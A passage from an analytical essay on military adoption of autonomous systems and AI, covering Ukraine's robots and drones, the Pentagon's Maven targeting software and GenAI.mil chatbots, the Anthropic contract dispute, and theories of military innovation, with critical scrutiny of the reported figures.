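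Robots reduce the number of people in danger far more than the number needed to do the work. Evacuating one wounded soldier usually requires at least half a dozen parts of the brigade to work together, Menichuk told Kyiv Post. An aerial drone checks the route, other drones guard the robot, and sometimes a second robot carrying jammers goes with it. In the operations centre, one soldier watches more than 25 video feeds.

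Trenches may also have to change so that robots can move through them. Tonya Levchuk of the Liberty Ukraine Foundation told the Lowy Institute that they should be wider, smoother and better covered.

### Months of pilot training

Ukraine greatly expanded its drone pilot schools during the war, but it could not make people learn much faster. It trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and more than 30 training centres do this work. Soldiers say an FPV pilot needs three months of training, which puts the 2025 total at about 12,500 person-years.

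Ground robots are harder still to operate, and doctrine has not caught up with the number of machines. Officials told Washington Technology that an aerial pilot can't simply sit down and run a ground mission. In Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*, a manufacturer's finance director said that pilots of FPVs and bombers practise on simulators, but ground robot operators have none. Another person interviewed for the article had seen operators use the same supply route for half a year, which makes an ambush easy.

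Better AI could shorten pilot training. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in as little as 30 minutes to a day. That probably covers only the software's own functions, not other skills a pilot needs, such as planning a route or recognising a decoy. Ukraine was still recruiting thousands of pilots well after these drones appeared.

### Two answers to jamming

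Jamming is worst near the target, where an attack drone most needs its pilot. A radio signal in open air weakens with the square of the distance. A drone 5 km from its pilot and 100 metres from a jammer of equal power receives the jammer's signal 2,500 times as strongly as the pilot's. Hills and buildings may also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends.

Guidance software can take over for this last stretch. The pilot flies the drone to the area and chooses a target on the screen. The software then follows the target from one camera image to the next and keeps steering towards it even if the link fails. According to CSIS, target recognition used to work from about 300 metres and now works from an average of 1 km in combat, or 2 km in good conditions.

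The same study gives the best-known evidence that this helps. Drones reached their targets 10 to 20 percent of the time without AI-assisted navigation and 70 to 80 percent of the time with it. CSIS describes this as a three- to fourfold improvement, although its ranges allow for a factor of 3.5 to 8.

These figures come from a study based largely on interviews with people who make and use the drones, not from a controlled trial. Units may also have used the better drones for easier targets or given them to better pilots. CSIS adds that precision was low, so "reaching a target" could mean arriving within a reasonable distance of it. Steckler still cited these figures in August 2026.

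The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells guidance modules for about $300. If an attack drone costs $500 and 15 percent of drones reach their targets without a module, the cost per successful drone is about $3,300. With a module, each drone costs $800, and if 75 percent reach their targets, the cost per successful drone falls to about $1,070. The module would pay for itself even if it raised the success rate only to 24 percent.

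Fibre-optic cable is a much simpler answer to jamming, and the winner of the Pentagon's first Drone Dominance contest used it. The fibre carries video and commands as pulses of light, so there is no radio link to jam, and hills don't block the video. The pilot can see clearly until impact and can still change targets or call off the attack.

A fibre-optic cable limits the drone's range to the cable's length, its spool adds weight, and the fibre can snag or break. It also doesn't reduce the need for pilots. Tracking software adds little weight and works beyond the reach of a cable, but it can lose the target or follow the wrong one. Fibre competes well because a trained person with a clear picture still recognises things better than a cheap computer on a small drone.

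The two methods come close to a real-life version of the test for what holds a system back. Fibre removes the jamming problem without changing the drone's autonomy, while guidance software improves autonomy but doesn't stop the jamming. Ukrainian units have adopted both, so either change was enough to make attack drones more useful. Jamming was a serious constraint, but AI could partly overcome it, so the strong claim that better AI would not have changed the outcome fails for these drones.

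### Why fully autonomous drones are still rare

Ukraine has removed many of the operational constraints blamed for the slow spread of military AI but still makes little use of full autonomy, which is the best evidence against that explanation. It approves new drones in weeks, can buy guidance cheaply and badly needs to spare its soldiers, so it would have every reason to use good autonomous drones if they existed.

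CSIS concluded in March 2025 that full autonomy was absent from the battlefield mainly because the technology, especially AI, was not good enough. Sensors failed in bad weather, and software had trouble following fast or camouflaged targets. The 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine's forces began buying in 2024 would have made up about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones the country built that year.

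Although AI has improved a great deal since then and many FPV drones now carry some, Steckler reached much the same conclusion 17 months later. Fully autonomous systems have not spread widely because humans still outperform them, and a mistake by an armed machine can have very serious consequences. Steckler doesn't cite a direct test of pilots against software, but the conclusion agrees with the earlier interviews and explains why Ukraine keeps training so many pilots. Coordinated swarms are also immature. In January 2026 The Fourth Law's chief executive called the state of swarming "overstated".

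One reply is that limited power, an operational constraint, causes some of the weakness, because small drones can't run the best models. Steckler thinks capable autonomy is within reach for large aircraft such as Anduril's YFQ-44A, an uncrewed companion for fighter jets, but will take significant breakthroughs for small, cheap drones. Power isn't the only cause, though, because low-flying drones also lack good training data. The satellite images that help high-flying aircraft navigate show the ground from a very different angle.

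Ground robots have a similar problem. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that crossing a battlefield requires huge processing power. Putting the computer on the robot makes the robot more expensive and complicated, but keeping the computer elsewhere requires a link that the enemy can jam.

The limits of AI probably prevented full autonomy, but Ukraine could still adopt uncrewed systems by having people do what the software couldn't. The result was millions of remotely controlled machines, some of which had a modest amount of AI.

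### Who decides to attack

Ukrainian officials also say they want people to keep control. One told Washington Technology that a soldier must control and coordinate "everything that happens in war". In the same article, Kryzhanivska, an independent analyst, said that letting robots decide whom to kill would be "a very dangerous development" because Ukrainian forces are fighting in places where civilians still live, including children and elderly people. Small Wars Journal later misattributed her remark to an official.

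In practice the line is less clear. With guidance software, a person chooses the target but may be unable to call off the attack once the link fails. The Pentagon would class such a drone as semi-autonomous because an operator selected the target. Ganzha, citing Bild, writes in a headline that some ground robots attack Russian positions "on their own", which could mean without an operator or just without infantry beside them.

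It is hard to tell how much these ethical limits hold back autonomy, since the software isn't yet good enough for Ukraine to gain much by dropping them. CSIS found that Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon. Its forces wanted people to make only the decision to attack, with as much autonomy as would be useful in the rest of the mission. CSIS expected that people might later shift towards supervising the machines, with the ability to overrule them.

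## Maven: AI software for targeting and intelligence

Maven, the US military's main AI software for finding and tracking targets, has no engine, battery or hull, so most of the faults that stopped robots and drones can't affect it. It had more than 100,000 users by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Reaching that number took nine years, much of which went into connecting separate data systems, getting new companies onto secure networks and fitting the software to the way soldiers work. Integration and doctrine therefore still limited its deployment, as did the power that data centres need.

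### From drone video to a single map

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that some of it was never reviewed. Satellites made the backlog worse. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, said one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images.

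In 2017 Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work set up a small team to bring AI to this kind of work and put Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer, in charge. The team's effort, Project Maven, began with computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. People train such software by labelling objects such as trucks and buildings in many pictures, until it can find similar objects in new pictures. In Maven, the software draws a yellow box around a possible target, and an analyst checks the label.

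Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, soon became the main contractor.

Recognising objects solved only part of the problem. Evidence about one target might include drone video, a radar image, an intercepted message and a written report, each in a different system and format. Analysts sometimes had to consult printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor later said they spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. On those figures, perfect analysis software could save at most three hours of a 100-hour job, while cutting collection time by nine-tenths would save about 87 hours.

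Cukor's percentages are probably a rough impression, and they come from the project's founder. They also don't cover the video that nobody had time to watch, where the shortage was in analysis. Maven needed both better image recognition and a shared database. Even perfect recognition would have left analysts carrying results from one system to another, and a shared database alone would have left most of the video unwatched.

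Palantir's Maven Smart System puts the data on one map. In 2024 the version used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. A user can select a target, compare the aircraft or weapons that could hit it by distance, time and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work had previously required "eight or nine systems". By September the number given in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) was "six, eight, ten". The count is evidently imprecise, but both accounts describe one system doing work that used to require several.

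### Building the software with its users

The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys at short notice, did much to turn Maven into a working system. In 2020 its commander, General Michael Kurilla, told the corps to become the Army's first "AI-enabled corps", MeriTalk (2024) reports. That year it started an exercise called Scarlet Dragon as a tabletop game. The exercise now takes place three times a year, according to the Department of War. At first the corps used AI to find possible targets in surveillance data and passed them digitally to a unit that could fire. After several years of practice, it could pass on a target in less than a minute, C4ISRNET reported.

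*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the fullest account of this work. Between June 2023 and February 2024, the researchers interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors. They also watched one exercise. The study describes how the corps and its partners built the software but doesn't measure how often the software was right.

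Development ran in 90-day cycles in which the corps set goals instead of fixed requirements, the companies changed the software, and soldiers tried it in an exercise. The exercises began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Managers sometimes gave two companies the same task to see which did it better. Kurilla judged progress by how efficiently the corps handled targets, so the developers could change their plans if something didn't work.

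Company engineers sat beside soldiers during exercises, taught them to use the software and noted what frustrated them. Some also went with the corps on deployments abroad. When changing weather made the image recognition less accurate, soldiers could report the problem directly to the developers. Maven needed maintenance too, but engineers could do much of it by rewriting code.

Security rules make it hard for a new company to work on military networks. ECS Federal, the contractor that brought in the other firms, adapted a network built for sharing information in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya. The network had separate areas where companies could work with only the data and tools they needed. At least 21 companies took part, and interviewees thought there might have been as many as 70.

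Some soldiers at first thought Maven's software didn't work. Moving the project's focus from intelligence analysis to artillery took money from the intelligence community's plans. Some companies worked before they had a contract, or at a loss, which many start-ups could not have afforded.

The corps changed its software and its working methods together, which the Army never really did with the Shadow drone and the Apache. But the corps' version still had no guaranteed long-term funding in 2024. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered that the Maven Smart System become a programme of record, with a lasting place in the budget. The order also moved it fully under the Pentagon's AI office, now called the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America.

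### Twenty people instead of 2,000

Probasco's best-known finding is that a targeting cell of about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of an American cell from the Iraq war that began in 2003. The earlier cell, which many consider the most efficient in US military history, had the support of more than 2,000 staff. CSIS calls this the most striking public measure of Maven's gains, but it is quoting Probasco, so it doesn't independently confirm the result.

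The software probably saved less labor than the 100-to-1 ratio implies. The study doesn't explain how it measured performance, and one cell was in an exercise while the other was fighting a war. The 2,000 may include people who supported the cell from elsewhere, and the 20 presumably exclude the engineers, satellite operators and developers who supported them. The saving could still be very large, but the comparison doesn't show whether the smaller cell made more mistakes.

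Army leaders hope that units will eventually be able to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or reject. If a 20-person cell had to do that, each person would have 72 seconds per decision and no time for anything else.

### Counting targets in the Iran war

Large language models, which can read and write ordinary text, came later. In November 2024 Palantir and the AI company Anthropic announced that they would bring Anthropic's model, Claude, to classified networks. Analysts can use such a model to ask questions about the data in plain English, summarise documents, look for patterns in thousands of detections from the image software, and suggest courses of action.

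The most widely repeated figures for Maven's speed come from an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of the project. The official spoke to Katrina Manson for a book about Maven. In Steckler's summary, computer vision raised the number of targets processed a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

The US and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to a White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Al-Monitor (2026), citing CSIS, reported the pace of strikes after three weeks.

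| Reported figure | What it counts | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 a day | Targets processed before computer vision | Anonymous official, through Manson |
| 1,000 a day | Targets processed with computer vision | The same official |
| 5,000 a day | Targets processed after the addition of Claude | The same official |
| More than 1,000 | Targets struck in the first 24 hours | CSIS and media reports |
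| 300 to 500 a day | Pace of strikes after three weeks | CSIS, through Al-Monitor |
| More than 13,000 | Targets struck in 38 days | White House |

The official's three figures measure how fast the staff could work, not how many targets American forces attacked. They also don't measure accuracy, because a farm truck mistaken for a missile launcher would count the same as a real launcher.

The White House total works out to about 342 targets a day, a third of the rate that the official gave for Maven before Claude and 7 percent of the rate with it. Processing speed therefore probably didn't limit the bombing for most of the campaign. The limit could have been the number of aircraft, bombs, worthwhile targets or people to approve attacks, but it isn't clear from published accounts which it was.

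CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System. It seems to be comparing the number of strikes with the older processing rate that the official gave. But planners can prepare a long target list before a war starts, so the first day's total doesn't prove that the staff found 1,000 targets in a day.

It is also unclear how much Maven contributed. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* quotes Stanley as saying the campaign had used it for missions "across the entire battle space", but the Pentagon gave no specific examples. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how it had performed. According to the Arms Control Association, senior officials said Maven had helped identify the most important targets.

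Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave a different account in June. He said specialists made the target lists "independent of AI", and that the AI could then help decide when to strike, given the weather and the positions of friendly forces (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). The two accounts conflict unless officials mean different things by identifying a target, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell which is right.

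American forces used Maven heavily. Classified use rose 89 percent from one month to the next, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense. Daily use peaked at about 20 billion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. That is equivalent to 80,000 heavy users each going through 250,000 tokens a day. But automated tools may account for much of this use, and the volume of text doesn't show that it was useful.

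### Accuracy, law and strategy

On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly pupils. According to the Arms Control Association, The New York Times reported that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. Breaking Defense wrote that the cause was reportedly out-of-date intelligence. The published accounts don't establish whether Maven played any part in choosing the target. If the intelligence was out of date, faster software could have spread the error as easily as correct information, unless somebody checked it against newer evidence.

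The total of 13,000 doesn't show how many strikes hit their intended targets, how many civilians they killed, or whether the strikes were lawful. That last question depends on what commanders knew about each target, the harm to civilians they expected and the military advantage they hoped to gain.

Steckler argues that the bombing has struggled to produce favourable strategic results, and compares the number of targets to the bomb totals of the Vietnam War. This judgement covers the whole war, not only Maven. Good targeting software can't make up for a campaign that attacks the wrong things or has aims that bombing can't achieve.

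### The time people need

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot, RTÉ reported. He added that AI can do work in seconds that used to take hours or even days.

When AI speeds up the search for a target, waiting for approval takes up a larger share of the total time. Pilots told Steckler that they waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Suppose the search falls from two hours to one minute, but approval still takes an hour. The search is then 120 times as fast, but the whole process is only about three times as fast, taking 61 minutes instead of three hours.

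Approving more targets also takes more people. Checking 5,000 targets a day for ten minutes each would take about 104 people working eight-hour shifts. Shorter checks would take fewer people, but reviewers would be more likely to miss mistakes.

Not all of this time is a delay that better AI could remove. More reliable software might justify quicker checks of whether an object is a tank. But commanders also have to weigh an attack's value against the harm it may cause, and they remain responsible under the law.

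### GenAI.mil: chatbots for the whole department

The Pentagon introduced general-purpose AI much faster. On 9 December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a website that gave troops, civilian staff and contractors access to Google's Gemini for unclassified work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told everyone to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately", as Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

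DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* reported that some Army staff thought the GenAI.mil announcement on their screens might be the work of hackers. Users had little guidance and no formal training. One senior enlisted leader in the Air Force refused to use the site until somebody explained what it was for, while an infantry corporal used it to write his company's standing procedures.

The number of users rose quickly, but officials have counted them in different ways. GenAI.mil had 1.1 million unique users by February, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026). In June, Michael said 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", up from 80,000 in December. Kelley (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* that the total was almost 1.7 million by early July.

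In September another official, James Mazol, gave a more careful breakdown in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). About 1.7 million people had used the site at some point, and about 500,000 seemed to use it nearly every day. Michael's "every day" figure was probably the total number of people who had ever tried it. But the same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a senior official's figure that doesn't fit Mazol's total. The two officials may have counted accounts or visits differently. The half a million regular users are the best available measure of adoption, though that number is an official's estimate.

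Most of the known uses are office work, such as emails, award nominations, performance reviews and job descriptions. Michael said a report to Congress that once took 200 hours of staff time could now take five. This is an official's example, not a measured average, and it doesn't show how long people spent checking the result. By April staff had also created 100,000 "agents", according to DefenseScoop (2026). Many of these may be simple.

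An instructional designer on contract to the Joint Chiefs of Staff described the limits of these AI tools in DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*. The designer's agent could write a news briefing every morning but couldn't email it to anyone. The site could analyse survey results but couldn't produce a spreadsheet, so users had to copy the text and build the table themselves. It also couldn't access the department's shared files. This poor connection to everyday office software wasted some of the time the language model saved.

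Training has improved since the launch. By June, 50,000 people had signed up for courses, and others were on a waiting list. That was only about 3 percent of the 1.5 million users Michael reported.

New models have arrived more slowly than the Pentagon wants. Its January memo set a target of making models available within 30 days of their public release. The Pentagon announced in February that ChatGPT would join the site, but the model went live only on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Approving a new supplier probably takes longer than updating an existing supplier's model, so the next version may come faster.

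### Scattered data and busy computers

Maven connected many sources, but much military data remains hard to use. Steckler writes that the manager of an Army AI programme told reporters in 2024 that the Army's data was in "pretty tough shape", unlabelled and spread across many places. A technology officer for the Navy's surface fleet said the Navy kept only a tiny percentage of the data its warships produced. Better models could sort and label some of the Army's data, but they could not learn from data the Navy never saved.

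Some of the remaining barriers are rules and habits. In April 2025 the GAO, Congress's audit agency, criticised the Pentagon's wider plan to connect sensors and commanders across the services. According to CSIS, it found duplicated work, restrictive data rules and no framework to guide the effort.

Commanders may put off installing software they don't yet trust, even when it is ready. One warship captain delayed an AI update during the 2024 fighting with the Houthis. Probasco also describes operators who switched off Maven's algorithms because they had noticed a loss of accuracy. They knew the software well enough to judge when it was failing.

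Computing capacity has become another limit. After the first weeks of the Iran war, Stanley said his biggest fear had shifted from the enemy to whether the department could keep up with demand. It can't rent space in an ordinary commercial data centre for secret work, which requires computers cut off from other networks. The Pentagon has asked for almost $30 billion for fiscal 2027 to expand its computing, but Michael worries that electricity shortages and local opposition to data centres will hinder the expansion. Better AI could help if it needed less computing for each task, but more useful AI would also attract more users.

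Demand for Maven is still growing. Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that the Marine Corps widened access to Maven across the service from 1 October.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Claude provided Maven's language features. The two sides fell out in 2026 while renegotiating their July 2025 contract. The Pentagon wanted the right to "any lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to drop terms that restricted Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons.

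The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who should set limits on the Pentagon's use of the model. Under the Pentagon's wording, the law would be the only limit. Anthropic wanted to keep some restrictions of its own, which would matter most for uses that are legal but that the company opposes, such as some autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which requires defence contractors to remove Claude from the products they use in Pentagon work. President Donald Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court, with mixed early results. The dispute began before the bombing of Iran, but American forces still used Maven with Claude in that war.

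Replacing Claude was difficult because the Pentagon had relied on one supplier. Palantir says its software can work with different models, but Michael said each model takes a lot of work to install on classified systems, so the department couldn't just switch to another. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their technology on classified networks.

The two sides disagreed about which uses of Claude should be permitted, so a more capable model would not have settled the dispute. None of the five operational constraints caused it either, though poor integration made it more disruptive. Finding new suppliers did not end the political problem. Google, which left Project Maven in 2018 after its employees objected, lifted its ban on AI for weapons in 2025. Steckler reports that OpenAI and Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, both faced criticism and resignations after they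 signed Pentagon contracts without the restrictions Anthropic had demanded.

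## What decided each case, and whether the explanation holds

Operational constraints slowed Maven and helped put the robot mule into storage, but that doesn't prove they decided either result. A constraint decided a case only if perfect autonomy would not have got the system adopted while the constraint remained, and removing the constraint would have got it adopted with its autonomy unchanged. Only two of the eight cases come close to meeting both conditions.

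| Case | What it could do | Main constraint | Adopted with perfect autonomy, same constraint? | Adopted with constraint removed, same autonomy? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot mule (LS3) | Carry 400 lb over rough ground behind a leader | Engine noise | Not for patrols, perhaps for supply | Uncertain | Marines stored it in 2015 |
| Robotic Combat Vehicle | Scout under close remote control | Short radio link | Possibly | Possibly | Army cancelled it in 2025 |
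| Shadow drone with Apaches | Find and mark targets | Poor fit with the helicopters | Probably not | Probably | Army ended the pairing in 2025 |
| Snakehead | Make short underwater trips | No submarine free to carry it | Almost certainly not | Probably, at least for the next phase | Navy gave it up in 2022 |
| Large uncrewed ship (LUSV) | Never built, though smaller test ships crossed oceans | Engine maintenance | Probably not | No | Navy merged it into a medium design |
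| Replicator's drones | Fly and strike, mostly with one operator each | Slow buying and production | No | Probably | Hundreds arrived instead of thousands |
| Ukraine's attack drones | Hit targets under a pilot's control | Jamming | Yes | Yes | Ukraine builds them by the million |
| Maven | Recognise objects in images | Scattered data | Only in part | Only in part | More than 100,000 people use it |

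The Shadow and Snakehead support the strong claim, that a constraint decided the outcome and better AI would not have changed it. Both drones failed mainly because they didn't fit the machines they were meant to work with, which software could not fix. The Shadow needed a runway and the Apaches did not, and Snakehead was too wide for a torpedo tube. There is less evidence that a better fit would have been enough. For the Shadow it is mainly one pilot's account of working with a better drone, and for Snakehead it is the record of a smaller drone that did fit its submarine.

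Five cases support only the weak claim, that constraints delayed a system, reduced its numbers or changed its role. The robot mule comes closest to supporting the strong claim, because it would have been too loud for a patrol even with perfect software, but a silent mule might also have failed. For the Robotic Combat Vehicle and Ukraine's drones, better AI was one way to work around the radio problem. The Navy dropped the large ship even though its engines had passed their tests. Maven needed both good image recognition and integrated data.

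Replicator supports neither claim. Contracts and factories caused most of its shortfall, and they are neither operational constraints nor limits of the AI.

The other two armed ground robots don't change this count, because SWORDS had no AI to improve and Russia put the Uran-9 into service despite its faults.

### Selection and the Autonomous Land Vehicle

These eight cases are not a random sample. They are well known partly because a working robot that fails because its engine is too loud makes a good story. The sample is also biased because programmes with weak software tend to end in the laboratory, before soldiers can complain about noise or spare parts. Programmes that reach the troops have already passed some test of their software, so studying only those will exaggerate how often operational constraints are to blame.

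Such a study misses programmes like DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle. In 1983 the agency began a large computing programme, and it used the vehicle, an eight-wheeled robot, to show the armed forces what the research could do. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA at the time had to justify most of its spending by near-term military value.

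DARPA wanted the vehicle to reach 80 km/h on roads by 1990 and 10 km/h across country by 1989, according to the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002). The vehicle reached 20 km/h on roads. Across country it drove at 3.5 to 5 km/h and completed about 75 percent of its runs.

Even that result overstated the vehicle's ability, because the engineers chose routes with no obstacles too small for it to detect. It could reliably detect only things at least two to three feet (60 to 90 cm) high. Ditches were a major problem, and it drove mostly in daylight and dry weather. It could also mistake a dense bush for a solid obstacle, a fault the robot mule still had 25 years later.

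The sensors explain part of the gap. The vehicle's laser scanner reached 20 metres ahead and scanned twice a second. At 5 km/h, the vehicle had about 14 seconds before it reached an object at the edge of the scanner's range. At 80 km/h, it would have had 0.9 seconds, or fewer than two scans.

A person in a pickup truck drove the cross-country course at 10 km/h, the speed DARPA wanted from the Autonomous Land Vehicle. The ground was therefore passable, and the robot was limited by its sensors, computers and software. A quieter engine or more spare parts would not have helped. Better AI soon made a large difference on roads. ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer by watching a person drive, exceeded 80 km/h in 1991, but the Autonomous Land Vehicle programme had ended in 1989.

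O'Donnell also blames the limited computers of the 1980s, but adds that military robots of the period had no clear tactical problem to solve. If the software hadn't stopped the vehicle, doctrine might therefore have done so later. Gwern's *ARPA and SCI*, which reviews a history of the wider computing programme, suggests that many of the programme's goals were premature.

One counterexample proves that weak AI can stop a programme, but not how often it does. A fair count would include every autonomy programme that a military began in a given decade, even those that never left the laboratory, and apply the same two-part test to each. Two out of eight is not an estimate of that count's result. The true share is probably lower, since these cases already looked like good examples before they were tested.

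The choice of test routes also casts doubt on claims that a system "worked in trials". The National Research Council warned that two later Army programmes had likewise used obstacles that their robots could detect, so the robots' speeds in those tests were little evidence of how fast they could cross unknown ground. When troops later reject such a robot for its noise, its software may also be weaker than the trial results suggest.

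The Diplomat's *Militaries Are Planning for an Autonomous Revolution* goes further, arguing that autonomy itself may be the hard part. It says a military delivery robot would face surroundings as complicated as those in which many self-driving cars failed, and that armed forces would have no reason to accept more failures than civilian regulators do. The point about surroundings is sound, but the one about failures is wrong for Ukraine, which accepts heavy losses of robots because the alternative is to send soldiers.

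### Noise and power are technical limits too

A loud engine is as much a technical failing as a clumsy robot, so calling noise or battery weight "operational" can wrongly suggest that the technology was ready and only the military was not. Steckler classes weight and power as technical problems, so by that classification a technical problem stopped the robot mule.

This complaint about the label is fair, but the explanation still holds because it concerns whether better AI would have saved the system. Calling engine noise a "technical" problem does not change the answer.

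The complaint does affect how long a limit will last. Critics said the US Army's first tanks were "noisy and overheated easily", O'Donnell reports, and their top speed was 5.5 mph (9 km/h). Between 1923 and 1943 the Army and American industry developed 51 light and 38 medium variants on the way to the M4 Sherman of the Second World War. Engineers can fix noise and heat, but this may take many years and many failed designs. To solve Snakehead's problem, its designers only had to agree early on with the people planning the submarines, without inventing anything.

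Steckler writes that models capable of reasoning, when run on a drone's small computer, take far longer to decide than a battle allows. Reliable navigation without satellites needs several kinds of sensor, and each adds weight and uses power. A more efficient model would reduce the load on the battery as well as the computer, so the power shortage on small drones is partly a limit of the AI. The robot mule was different because most of its energy went into moving its legs and its load.

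### Budget fights behind the official reasons

An official who cancels a programme can cite a practical reason rather than admit that the money went to another programme. The Army dropped the Robotic Combat Vehicle while looking for 8 percent cuts, and the robot mule's contract had expired by the time the Marines complained about its noise.

Money and operational constraints can both be part of the cause, though. A budget cut forces a service to choose what to give up, and a machine that troops struggle to use is an easy choice. A more useful question is whether the system would have survived the same cut without its operational constraint.

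Some of the evidence doesn't depend on officials' honesty. The Navy's drone was four feet wide and could not fit through a 21-inch tube. The accounts of Marines who used the mule in Hawaii support the explanation that it was too noisy, as does the weight of the batteries that would have replaced its engine. The Robotic Combat Vehicle is weaker evidence because the radio link's role in that decision is only inferred.

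Politics can also keep a system in service or production. Steckler describes how the Air Force tried for more than a decade to retire the Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, and spend the money on one better able to withstand electronic warfare. Congress's appropriations committees repeatedly blocked the plan because they disliked the proposed replacements. Members of both parties also fought to keep building the Littoral Combat Ship, a troubled class of small warship, because it supported thousands of jobs. Whether a system survives or is cancelled is therefore poor evidence of whether it suits the force.

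### Constraints that better autonomy can remove

The most damaging objection is that better autonomy can sometimes remove the constraint. Steckler points out that a drone that navigates without satellites and makes its own decisions gives a jammer much less to attack. Better autonomy can also reduce how many operators are needed and how much training they require. These limits all exist because a person has to watch or steer the machine. Perfect software would not fix a blocked fuel filter, a short battery life or a missing runway.

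This is why the Robotic Combat Vehicle and Ukraine's drones don't support the strong claim. It also makes the robot mule weaker evidence for that claim, since a mule that could travel alone would not have given away a patrol's position.

But autonomy creates constraints as well. Uncrewed ships have a maintenance problem precisely because they have no crew.

Machines with more autonomy will probably also need more testing, which is already expensive. Steckler cites a RAND report that puts testing at 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons. Autonomy also doesn't always remove the need for people. Waymo's self-driving taxis have large sensors and batteries and stay on roads the company has checked, but they still rely on remote workers in difficult situations.

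Assuming perfect autonomy that needs no extra weight, power or testing therefore favors AI. This makes the results for the Shadow and Snakehead more convincing, because even such software would probably not have saved them.

### Theories of how military technology spreads

In a 2010 book, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, set out adoption-capacity theory, the best-known theory of why some armed forces adopt an innovation and others don't. Under this theory, the spread of an innovation depends mostly on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it. A state with plenty of money but a rigid military may buy the equipment without learning the new way of fighting.

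A Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* gives his main examples. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and reorganisation, so most navies have preferred to counter them with submarines and anti-ship missiles. Nuclear weapons are expensive but need less reorganisation. Suicide bombing costs little but is hard for an established group to adopt, which is how Horowitz explains why the Provisional IRA never did.

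Several of the AI and drone cases fit into the same scheme, though where to put them is a matter of judgement.

| | Little reorganisation | Much reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost** | Office chatbots on GenAI.mil | Suicide bombing, Ukraine's attack drones, the Shadow with Apaches |
| **High cost** | Nuclear weapons | Carrier warfare, the Robotic Combat Vehicle, large uncrewed ships |

The theory fits the extremes. GenAI.mil spread within months, while the expensive machines that needed new kinds of unit never reached regular use. It fits less well in the top right corner, where Ukraine's drones succeeded and the Shadow failed. The obvious difference is that Ukraine was fighting for its survival. Horowitz could reply that the invasion made Ukraine's forces more willing to change, but that would be explaining the result after the fact.

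A good test requires a measure of an organisation's flexibility that doesn't depend on knowing the result. Horowitz used age as the measure for terrorist groups, but critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international relations, argued that size would be better. Neither measure can distinguish between units of the same army. The 18th Airborne Corps, which built its work around Maven, and the aviation units that neglected the Shadow belonged to the same old, very large organisation.

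Horowitz (2018) also argues in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a particular weapon. If so, each use of AI has its own costs and requires its own changes, and a military can adopt one quickly and another slowly. The contrast between GenAI.mil and the ground robots supports this.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli pay more attention to the support that drones need. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), they distinguish the challenge of building an advanced drone from that of adopting one, which requires the right organisation and infrastructure. They conclude that fears about the spread of drone warfare were greatly exaggerated.

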